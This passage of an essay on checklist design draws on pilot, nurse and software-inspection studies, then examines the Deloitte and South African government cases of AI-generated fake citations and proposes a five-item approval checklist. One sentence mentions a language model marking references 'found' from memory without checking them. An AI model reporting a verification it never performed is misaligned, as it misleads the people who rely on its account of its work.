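The 2010 experiment found a similar limit to writing values down. Its new list made nurses copy the pump settings before they looked at the prescription, which should have prevented them from seeing what they expected. Yet they caught no more wrong settings than before. The researchers later realised that nurses could still assume a match when they compared the completed form with the prescription. An item that asks for a value should therefore also make someone compare it, detail by detail, with a second source.

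### Names that mean one thing

A specific item is useful only if everyone understands its words the same way. Degani and Wiener found that aircraft manufacturers variously called the switch used in starting an engine the engine master switch, the master lever, the start lever or the engine switch, and that throttles had at least four names too. A pilot who moves between aircraft types has to work out what an item refers to before checking it. One airline had begun to standardise the names across its documents, and Degani and Wiener recommend that others try the same.

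Short phrases can also be misunderstood when a single word changes their meaning. In one incident, a controller radioed a crew to "taxi short of taxiway Lima", which meant stopping before it. The pilots, who were busy with checklists and paperwork in a noisy cockpit, understood it as an instruction to taxi via Lima. A checklist item has the same weakness if changing one word reverses its meaning. The studies that Degani and Wiener draw on recommend a small vocabulary of common words that people are unlikely to mishear.

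Well-chosen wording helps only if pilots use it. On observed flights, some pilots replaced the standard checklist responses with phrases such as "fuel—we are OK" or a thumbs-up. The other pilot then has no stated fuel quantity to compare with the gauge and may not know which item was answered. Pilots who did this might have found the standard wording clumsy, or wanted to show some individuality or appear competent.

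### A list of questions, or something to search for

Checking a pump setting takes seconds, but a reviewer of a long document has to find errors without knowing where they are or how many exist. Software engineers face this problem when they inspect a requirements specification, the document that states what a program must do. Many organisations give every reviewer the same checklist of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" A reviewer can answer yes without finding or comparing anything.

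Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared this practice with two alternatives. The 48 participants were computer science graduate students working in teams of three. Some teams read without a checklist but had a list of the types of fault that specifications can contain. In other teams, all three members used the same checklist, which the researchers had compiled from several industrial ones.

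The remaining teams used what the researchers called scenarios, which gave each reviewer step-by-step instructions for a different search. One looked for data that the document described inconsistently, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. A scenario might tell the reviewer to identify at least one function that used a particular output. If he couldn't find one, the document probably had a fault.

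Each team inspected two specifications. One, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, was 24 pages long and contained 42 known faults. The other, for a car's cruise control, was 31 pages long and contained 26. All the faults had arisen naturally. Reviewers had up to two hours to read alone, then up to two hours to agree on a joint list of faults.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, a follow-up with almost the same title, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. These are the average shares of known faults that the teams found:

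| Reviewers and document | No checklist | General checklist | Assigned searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams with assigned searches did best in every row, and teams with the general checklist did worst. The difference between the checklist and no checklist could be chance for students, but professionals did significantly better without a checklist. Although the result for professionals comes from only four inspections with each method, it gives no reason to think the general checklist helped.

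Porter and Votta argue that the checklist's questions were too general and came with no method for answering them. The checklist also left out some types of fault that reviewers without one had to look for, so anyone who followed it strictly could have missed them. Working through the questions may also have taken time that reviewers could have spent reading, but the experiment did not measure this.

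The scenarios gave reviewers more precise instructions but also divided the work among them, so their success is not purely a matter of wording. Three people with the same checklist may spend much of their time finding the same faults. A fair test of wording would give every member of a team the same precise instructions. Teams that began with scenarios also used them for their second inspection, in case what they had learned affected how they used the other methods. Some of those teams may have been better to begin with, which would have improved the results for scenarios.

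The scenarios were also narrow, and Porter and Votta estimate that they addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Teams using the scenarios still found more faults overall, but a designer who assigns three searches risks having nobody look for a fourth kind of error.

However, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment independently and reported in 1997 that they had found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. The advantage may therefore depend on the scenarios, the documents or the reviewers' training. The evidence for assigned searches is promising but unsettled.

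The team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. The professionals discovered 5 per cent of the known faults for the first time at a meeting, but they left out 6.7 per cent that someone had already found alone. Reviewers had written down the page and line of each suspected fault beforehand, so missing notes do not explain the omissions. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of reporting these faults, or that reviewers could no longer reconstruct what was wrong. A review process should keep each person's written findings even if the group does not take them up.

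### Reviewing text that an AI has written

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people review AI-written text both with and without a structured list or specific verification steps. How item wording affects such reviews, and how much time it would add or save, is therefore unknown.

The older experiments suggest that specific steps should help reviewers more with figures that differ from their source than with unwise conclusions drawn from accurate figures. The first kind of error resembles a label that does not match an order, and the second resembles an order that is wrong for the patient. But a nurse has the label and the order in front of her, while a reviewer may have to search for a source or discover that it does not exist.

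A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant both kinds of error in AI-written reports and randomly assign reviewers to work with no checklist, a list of general questions, or a list of specific steps. They should give everyone the same time and count false alarms as well as errors caught, because people who expect errors may start to question correct statements.

### Writing an item that can fail

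The evidence supports a rule for rewriting vague items: name the detail to check and the independent source to compare it with, ask for what the source contains, and say which result stops the work. For a report with a cost estimate on its first page, the change might look like this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Figures checked | Find the page 1 cost estimate in the signed budget. Write down the amount and page number given there. If the amount differs from the draft, or you cannot find it, do not release the report. |

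A reviewer can tick the first version after reading the draft and finding nothing odd. He has to open the budget to complete the second honestly. The page number is useful because he cannot copy it from the draft or easily guess it. It also lets someone else repeat the check in a minute.

The experiments support some parts of this rule better than others. The armband line is the best evidence for naming the details and the place to look, although it also gave the job to a different nurse. The case for asking for a value rests on pilots' reports, and the speaking-aloud experiment suggests that a value alone may achieve little. None of the experiments compared items with and without a result that stops the work. That part of the rule follows from the purpose of a check, since people need to know what to do when the two amounts differ.

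The rewritten item covers only one figure, while "Figures checked" is worded to cover them all. Giving every figure its own line would soon make the list too long to use, so the designer has to choose the figures that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The new item also can't show whether the estimate was sensible. Someone who knows the project has to judge that, preferably as a task separate from the list of comparisons.

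## A worked checklist for a leader approving an AI-drafted report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte charged about A$440,000 and dated its final report 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist told the department that some of the works cited in the footnotes did not exist.

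The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released the journalist's query. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* credits University of Sydney academic Christopher Rudge with identifying the errors.

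Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist, from the Australian Financial Review, pointed out that the report quoted a Federal Court judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order had no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in it. Deloitte later corrected its summary of that case in the body of the report, but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

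The corrected version, which went online on 3 October, omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). Deloitte agreed to a partial refund after the department asked for the last instalment of A$97,587.11. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), lists further corrections on 3 February 2026.

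Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Its team had used generative AI at the end of the review for two "publishing related tasks", shortening an existing summary of the court case and completing and formatting the citations. The team gave the tool its full source list. People then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

By that account, AI changed the text after the main work was over, when reviewers had the least reason to reread the footnotes. It did not write most of the report.

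Little is known about who approved the report. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Neither letter names the person who released the report or describes what that person checked.

### What the department checked, before and after

The department's side is better documented. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues". Nine were broken web addresses, which shows that someone had been clicking on links, and the other three concerned page numbers.

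The footnotes for the invented works had no web addresses, so this check could not have caught them. A broken link can be a typing error or a sign that the source does not exist, but the official had treated all the broken links as formatting errors.

After the journalist's query, the department's staff went through the report and an accompanying statement line by line. For each reference they recorded a finding, a note and, where they could, a link to the source. They marked 59 entries for review. Karp (2025) reports in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* that the department called this a "quick review". Many of the 59 entries had only minor errors, such as a wrong year, but for about 20 of the final report's 141 footnotes the staff could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist.

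The same department therefore found far more errors with a table that required a source for each line than it had by clicking on links. The comparison isn't a fair test of the table, because the staff already knew by then that some references were false. But it shows that officials could find the errors without being experts in welfare law. Checking 141 footnotes at two minutes each would have taken one person less than five hours.

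The table also had a weakness. One document placed an article by Carney in the Monash University Law Review, and the other placed an article with the same title and year in the UNSW Law Journal Forum. The staff marked both "Accurate". They had evidently found the article but not checked the journal's name against the citation.

### A minister who did not check the bibliography

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. On 26 April, SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had withdrawn it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. A civil rights group wrote in a letter, cited in iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, that at least six of the 67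 sources were invented.

Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. But he said in the same interview, quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, that his office had taken the references as a given because it assumed honest staff would declare any reliance on AI.

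He had checked the argument and trusted the evidence, but it is hard to check an argument separately from its evidence. Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) reports that the problem affected three of the policy's six pillars. The policy cited one invented article, attributed to a real journal, to support its categories of high-risk AI. A minister could debate those categories without learning that the article did not exist.

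Others could have caught the problem before him. An opposition party, quoted by Cape Argus (2026), pointed out that such a policy passes through officials, advisers, lawyers and senior managers. Yet iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* reports that Malatsi told Parliament his department had learned of the invented references from the press. It isn't known what each of them had been asked to check. If nobody had the job of opening the references, more reviewers would not have helped much.

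### Where the cockpit comparison holds and where it fails

Approvers and pilots running a checklist both expect to find everything in order, because it usually is. They can also give the correct answer without looking, and may be short of time. For both, a late change can undo an earlier check, such as when a pilot is given a new runway or an AI tool reformats a report's footnotes on the last day.

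But a paragraph is harder to check than a flap lever, which has one correct setting for a given take-off and which a pilot can read in a second. Two competent specialists can disagree about whether a paragraph is right, and it can be misleading as a whole even when every sentence in it is accurate.

The dispute over Carney's article shows the difference. Anyone with a library catalogue can confirm that the cited title was wrong. The journalist also objected that Deloitte had used the article to support a recommendation, although the article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and the objection misguided. Someone has to read the article and the recommendation to judge that objection, because no checklist item can settle it.

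A checklist can therefore cover only the parts of a draft that can be checked as plainly as the position of a lever. A leader can check whether a reference exists, whether a quotation matches the original, and whether a cost estimate agrees with the signed budget.

The comparison also fails because the approver did not do the work. A do-confirm list gives pilots a second chance to get the flaps right, but a leader who confirms an AI draft that nobody has checked is checking it for the first time, often in a few minutes and without the sources in front of her.

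A hypothetical example shows how much that step can help. Suppose one AI draft in 20 has a wrong main figure and the leader misses half of these errors, so one draft in 40 goes out wrong. If an analyst first checks the figure against the budget and misses one error in ten, the rate falls to one in 400. That assumes the analyst works independently of the AI. If the analyst asks the same tool whether the figure is correct, it may repeat the mistake, and the rate could stay close to one in 40.

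An invented reference is also harder to spot than a misplaced lever. A pilot who looks properly at a lever set to zero can see that it is wrong, but a false citation can combine a plausible author, a real journal and a title that fits the argument. Looking harder at the page doesn't help, so the checker has to search for the source itself.

### Five items that can stop a signature

Suppose a department head must approve an 80-page report with 40 references, much of it drafted by AI. Her checklist could have five items. The form gives a person's name in place of each role, because nobody can ask a team afterwards what it saw.

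| Item | Checker | Answer to write down | Result that stops approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Main claim.** Find the source for the claim on which the chief recommendation most depends. | A specialist who did not draft the report | The sentence in the source that supports the claim, and its page number | There is no such sentence, or it supports less than the draft claims |
| **2. References.** Look up every reference in a library catalogue, publisher's site or court database. Compare author, title, publication and year. | A researcher who did not draft the report | For each reference, where it was found and which page of the draft cites it | A reference cannot be found, or nothing in the draft cites it |
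| **3. Quotations and summary figures.** Compare each with the original. | The same researcher | The page or paragraph of the original where each one appears | One is missing from the original or differs from it |
| **4. AI use and last change.** State which tools were used, for what, and when the text last changed. | The lead author | Tools, tasks, and the date and time of the last change | The text changed after items 1 to 3, and nobody has rechecked the changes |
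| **5. Leader's own look.** Draw one reference by lot and open it. | The department head | The title at the source, and what the source contributes to the draft | She cannot find it, or it does not match the researcher's record |

The main claim comes first because an error there would do the most harm. The second item would have caught the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, and the third would have caught the invented words attributed to the judge. The fourth covers the kind of late AI edit that damaged Deloitte's report. The fifth checks whether the researcher completed the second item.

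The requirement that the draft cite each reference comes from another South African case. Four days after Malatsi withdrew the AI policy, the country's home affairs department announced that it had withdrawn the reference list from a Cabinet-approved white paper on immigration. News24 had found that 102 of the 148 references were fake, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). In its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department concluded that someone had apparently generated the list after the paper was written, since the text did not cite the references. A researcher could have found the problem in minutes by looking for where the text cited the first entry.

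The form also needs a rule that when a reference fails a check, the drafter must show where the claim came from or remove it, rather than simply supply another reference. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford with the same real chapter in six places. The original footnotes had cited various page ranges, but the corrections gave no page numbers. A critic quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* noticed that the new version often replaced one false reference with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. His suspicion is reasonable, though a writer can also know something is true and forget where he read it.

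None of the five items covers whether the recommendation is wise. The Toronto experiment with nurses gives some reason to make that judgement separately from a series of comparisons. The department head could spend ten minutes asking the specialist from item 1 for the best argument against the recommendation. If the specialist has none, or has not thought about it, the department head has learned something that checking the references would not reveal.

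### Who does what, and what a machine may fill in

Staff should run the first three items as read-do, because nobody has made these checks yet and there is nothing to confirm. Read-do also suits people who check long reports only occasionally.

The leader uses the first four items as a do-confirm checklist. She reads the answers as well as the ticks, and asks about any that seem weak. For item 1, she can read the quoted sentence beside the claim and judge whether the sentence supports it, which takes a minute or two and needs no search. She does the fifth item herself, and should draw the reference only after the researcher has finished, so that nobody can prepare for it.

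An AI tool may prepare the form but should not fill in the answers. It can copy every reference, quotation and summary figure from the draft into the left-hand column, so the researcher doesn't have to find them. The researcher should then check the number of entries against the draft, since the tool may have missed some.

Ordinary software can go further with item 2 by searching a catalogue for the publisher's record. A matching record is evidence from outside the draft, much as a sensor reading is evidence of a flap's position. If the search returns nothing, the line can stay blank. A language model that writes "found" from memory has not done this check. A person should still open the source to see whether it supports the claim. For item 4, the document's edit history can supply the time of the last change more reliably than the author's memory.

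Deloitte's experience shows why leaders should not relax this rule for clerical work. The errors got in even though the firm's in-house AI tool had the complete source list and a style guide. The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But people also have less reason to check a tool's work closely when it is nearly always right.

### When to run the list

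The timetable for Deloitte's report set aside no time for investigating errors. On Tuesday 1 July the department proposed to send its comments by the end of Wednesday. Deloitte would handle edits and formatting and remove the word "DRAFT" on Thursday, then deliver the report on Friday. If someone had noticed on Wednesday that a cited book did not exist, the team would have had one day to find out how many others were false.

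Correcting the published report took five weeks from the first query, including an independent review under Deloitte's chief risk officer. Repairs may therefore take much longer than checks, and a designer should allow time for both. For an eighty-page report, items 1 to 3 could start a week before release, once the drafters stop changing the text. Items 4 and 5 should wait until the day the leader signs.

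This also follows Degani and Wiener's advice to check a very few things both early and late. If the lead author reports a change after the early checks, the researcher repeats them for the changed passages only. An edit to every footnote means checking every footnote again, which is a good reason to format the citations before the early checks.

The list cannot help a department head who receives the draft an hour before it must go out. Items 1 to 3 would have no answers, and a blank answer stops approval. She can postpone the release, cut the report to the parts people have checked, or publish it as an unchecked draft. All three may be embarrassing, but she will know what she is choosing.

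### What a small sample of references can catch

A leader short of time may prefer to open a few references and judge the rest by them. If 4 of the 40 are invented, the first one she opens at random has a 36 in 40 chance of being genuine. The second then has a 35 in 39 chance, and so on. For a list of *N* references of which *k* are false, the chance of finding at least one by opening *n* is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

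Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. The formula gives 43 per cent for five references and 70 per cent for ten. The table also applies it to the real cases and to a 2025 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492.

| Document | References or footnotes | Invented, incorrect or not found | Chance of finding one by opening 5 | Chance by opening 10 |
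|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 4 | 43% | 70% |
| South African AI policy | 67 | 6 | 38% | 64% |
| Deloitte's final report | 141 | about 20 | 54% | 80% |
| ENISA report | 492 | 26 | 24% | 42% |
| South African immigration white paper | 148 | 102 | over 99% | over 99% |

Almost any sample would have exposed the white paper. For the others, opening five references would have had a roughly even chance, or less, of exposing the problem. In the worked example, she would have to open 21 of the 40 references to have a 95 per cent chance, so she might as well ask someone to open them all.

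The figures also depend on her recognising every false reference she opens. If she notices only half of them, because she finds a similar title in a search and accepts it, her chance of catching at least one by checking five references falls from 43 to 23 per cent. The check is even less reliable if the drafter chooses the sample.

A small sample is more useful for testing the people who check the references than for testing any single draft. If the department head opens one reference in each draft, she has a 10 per cent chance of catching a draft like the one in the example. But if she approves 30 drafts a week and the staff let through four false references out of 40 in each, she has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false reference that week. She can then tell the staff what she found, which is the kind of feedback that improved the student pilots' checklists.

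Such a test works only if one bad result leads to a full recheck. Correcting only the reference she happened to open would leave the other three in place.

A sample can also be so small that it protects almost nobody. The UK Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, the department's experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. If they chose well, that could give a fair estimate of how often the tool goes wrong, but they almost certainly did not check the summary of any particular claimant's case.

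### Five items or twenty-five

A leader who reviews 30 drafts a week and spends two minutes on each checklist item needs five hours a week for a five-item list. A 25-item list takes 25 hours, more than half of a 40-hour week. If she still spends only five hours, she has 24 seconds for each item, which is enough to tick it but rarely enough to open a source.

The five hours do not include the staff's work. Looking up 40 references at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, so 30 such drafts a week would take 40 hours, a full-time job for item 2 alone. A leader with five hours can't take on that checking. Many organisations adopted AI drafting to save time and will not welcome the extra work. They can reduce it by asking for fewer references, issuing fewer reports, or reserving the full check for drafts that affect people's money, rights or safety.

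The two-minute figure is an assumption, and some items will take much longer. A specialist could take an hour to find the sentence that supports a main claim if the source is a long judgment. That hour costs little compared with an A$440,000 report, but it would be excessive for a routine letter.

### What official rules ask for

Government rules on approving AI-assisted documents are still developing. In April 2026, South Africa's home affairs department announced that it would introduce "AI checks and declarations" into its internal approval processes. Like the worked checklist, these cover how AI was used and come before approval. The announcement does not specify who makes the checks, what they must record or which results prevent a document's approval.

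The details matter because declaring AI use is a much weaker safeguard than checking the draft. Malatsi considers using AI in research or drafting unethical only when people don't declare it, but declaring it doesn't correct a false reference. Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about AI use, and the department says the firm acknowledged that its staff had not followed it.

A drafter's honest declaration can also be wrong. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the communications department's director-general told Parliament the false references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, although she would not confirm that this explained everything. If she is right, an official could have copied the references without using AI to write them. Item 2 would catch such references whatever their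 origin, but item 4 might not.

South Africa's remedy for the AI policy itself is closer to the worked list because it puts an independent check before the sign-off. A panel of seven outside experts will review the document and replace the flawed citations before the redraft goes to Cabinet (Polity, 2026). That is feasible for one national policy, but a department could not convene a panel for 30 drafts a week.

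### Ranking the choices for this task

No experiment has tested a checklist for approving AI-written drafts, so any ranking is partly judgement. This ranking gives most weight to the choices that would have changed the outcome in the Australian and South African cases.

| Rank | Design choice | What supports it | Status for AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone independent of the drafter and the AI checks first, step by step, and the leader confirms | Deloitte's own review missed errors that outsiders and the department's staff then found | Inference from one well-documented case |
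| 2 | Each item sends the checker to a named source and asks what it contains | The Toronto nurses' better results with a specific armband line | Evidence from hospitals, inference for documents |
| 3 | The check follows the last edit and leaves time for repairs | The flap check at Dallas, and Deloitte's late use of AI | Inference from cases |
| 4 | The leader's list is short | The hours are arithmetic; the loss of care on long lists rests on observation | Partly arithmetic, partly inference |
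| 5 | The most harmful error comes first | The argument about interruptions | Inference, and of little importance with five items |

The first choice matters more than wording because a well-worded item is useless if the only person who reads it has no time to open the source. Better instructions might have been enough for the invented books, since the department's staff did look at the references in July. They are less likely to have been enough for the main claim, which also needs a specialist.

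Keeping the list short would matter more if people ran it many times a day. The leader's five hours matter, but cutting her list to three items would save two hours and could remove the only check on a main claim or a quotation.

### Should a leader sign what she cannot verify?

Some people will object to using a checklist at all, because a leader who can't verify a draft should not sign it. Her signature leads readers to believe that someone responsible vouches for the contents, and a five-item form could make an empty assurance look respectable. The South African case supports this objection, since a chain of people passed the policy on and each could assume that somebody else had checked it.

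Taken literally, though, the objection would have ruled out most official signatures long before AI. Ministers approve budgets, bridge designs and vaccine schedules that they could not verify themselves. Their signatures mean they have used a reliable process and accept responsibility for the result. ASSAf (2026), South Africa's national science academy, similarly holds in its response to the withdrawn policy that researchers, policymakers and institutions share responsibility for the quality of evidence.

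Shared responsibility can easily end up with nobody taking it, so each item needs the name of the person responsible and an answer. The department head can approve the report without having opened all 40 references, but she needs to know who opened them, see what that person found, and test the record herself at a point nobody could predict.

Malatsi instead told his interviewer that one should go to "every detail, a comma", and that this makes the job increasingly difficult. A minister might manage that for one important policy, but not for 30 drafts a week. He would probably end up reading quickly and trusting what looked right.

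The objection holds only if nobody in the organisation has checked the main claim, or nobody is competent to judge it. The leader then has no process to rely on and should not sign. Item 1 is there to expose that case, because its answer line will be blank. She then has to remove the claim, decline to release the report, or find someone who can fill in the line.
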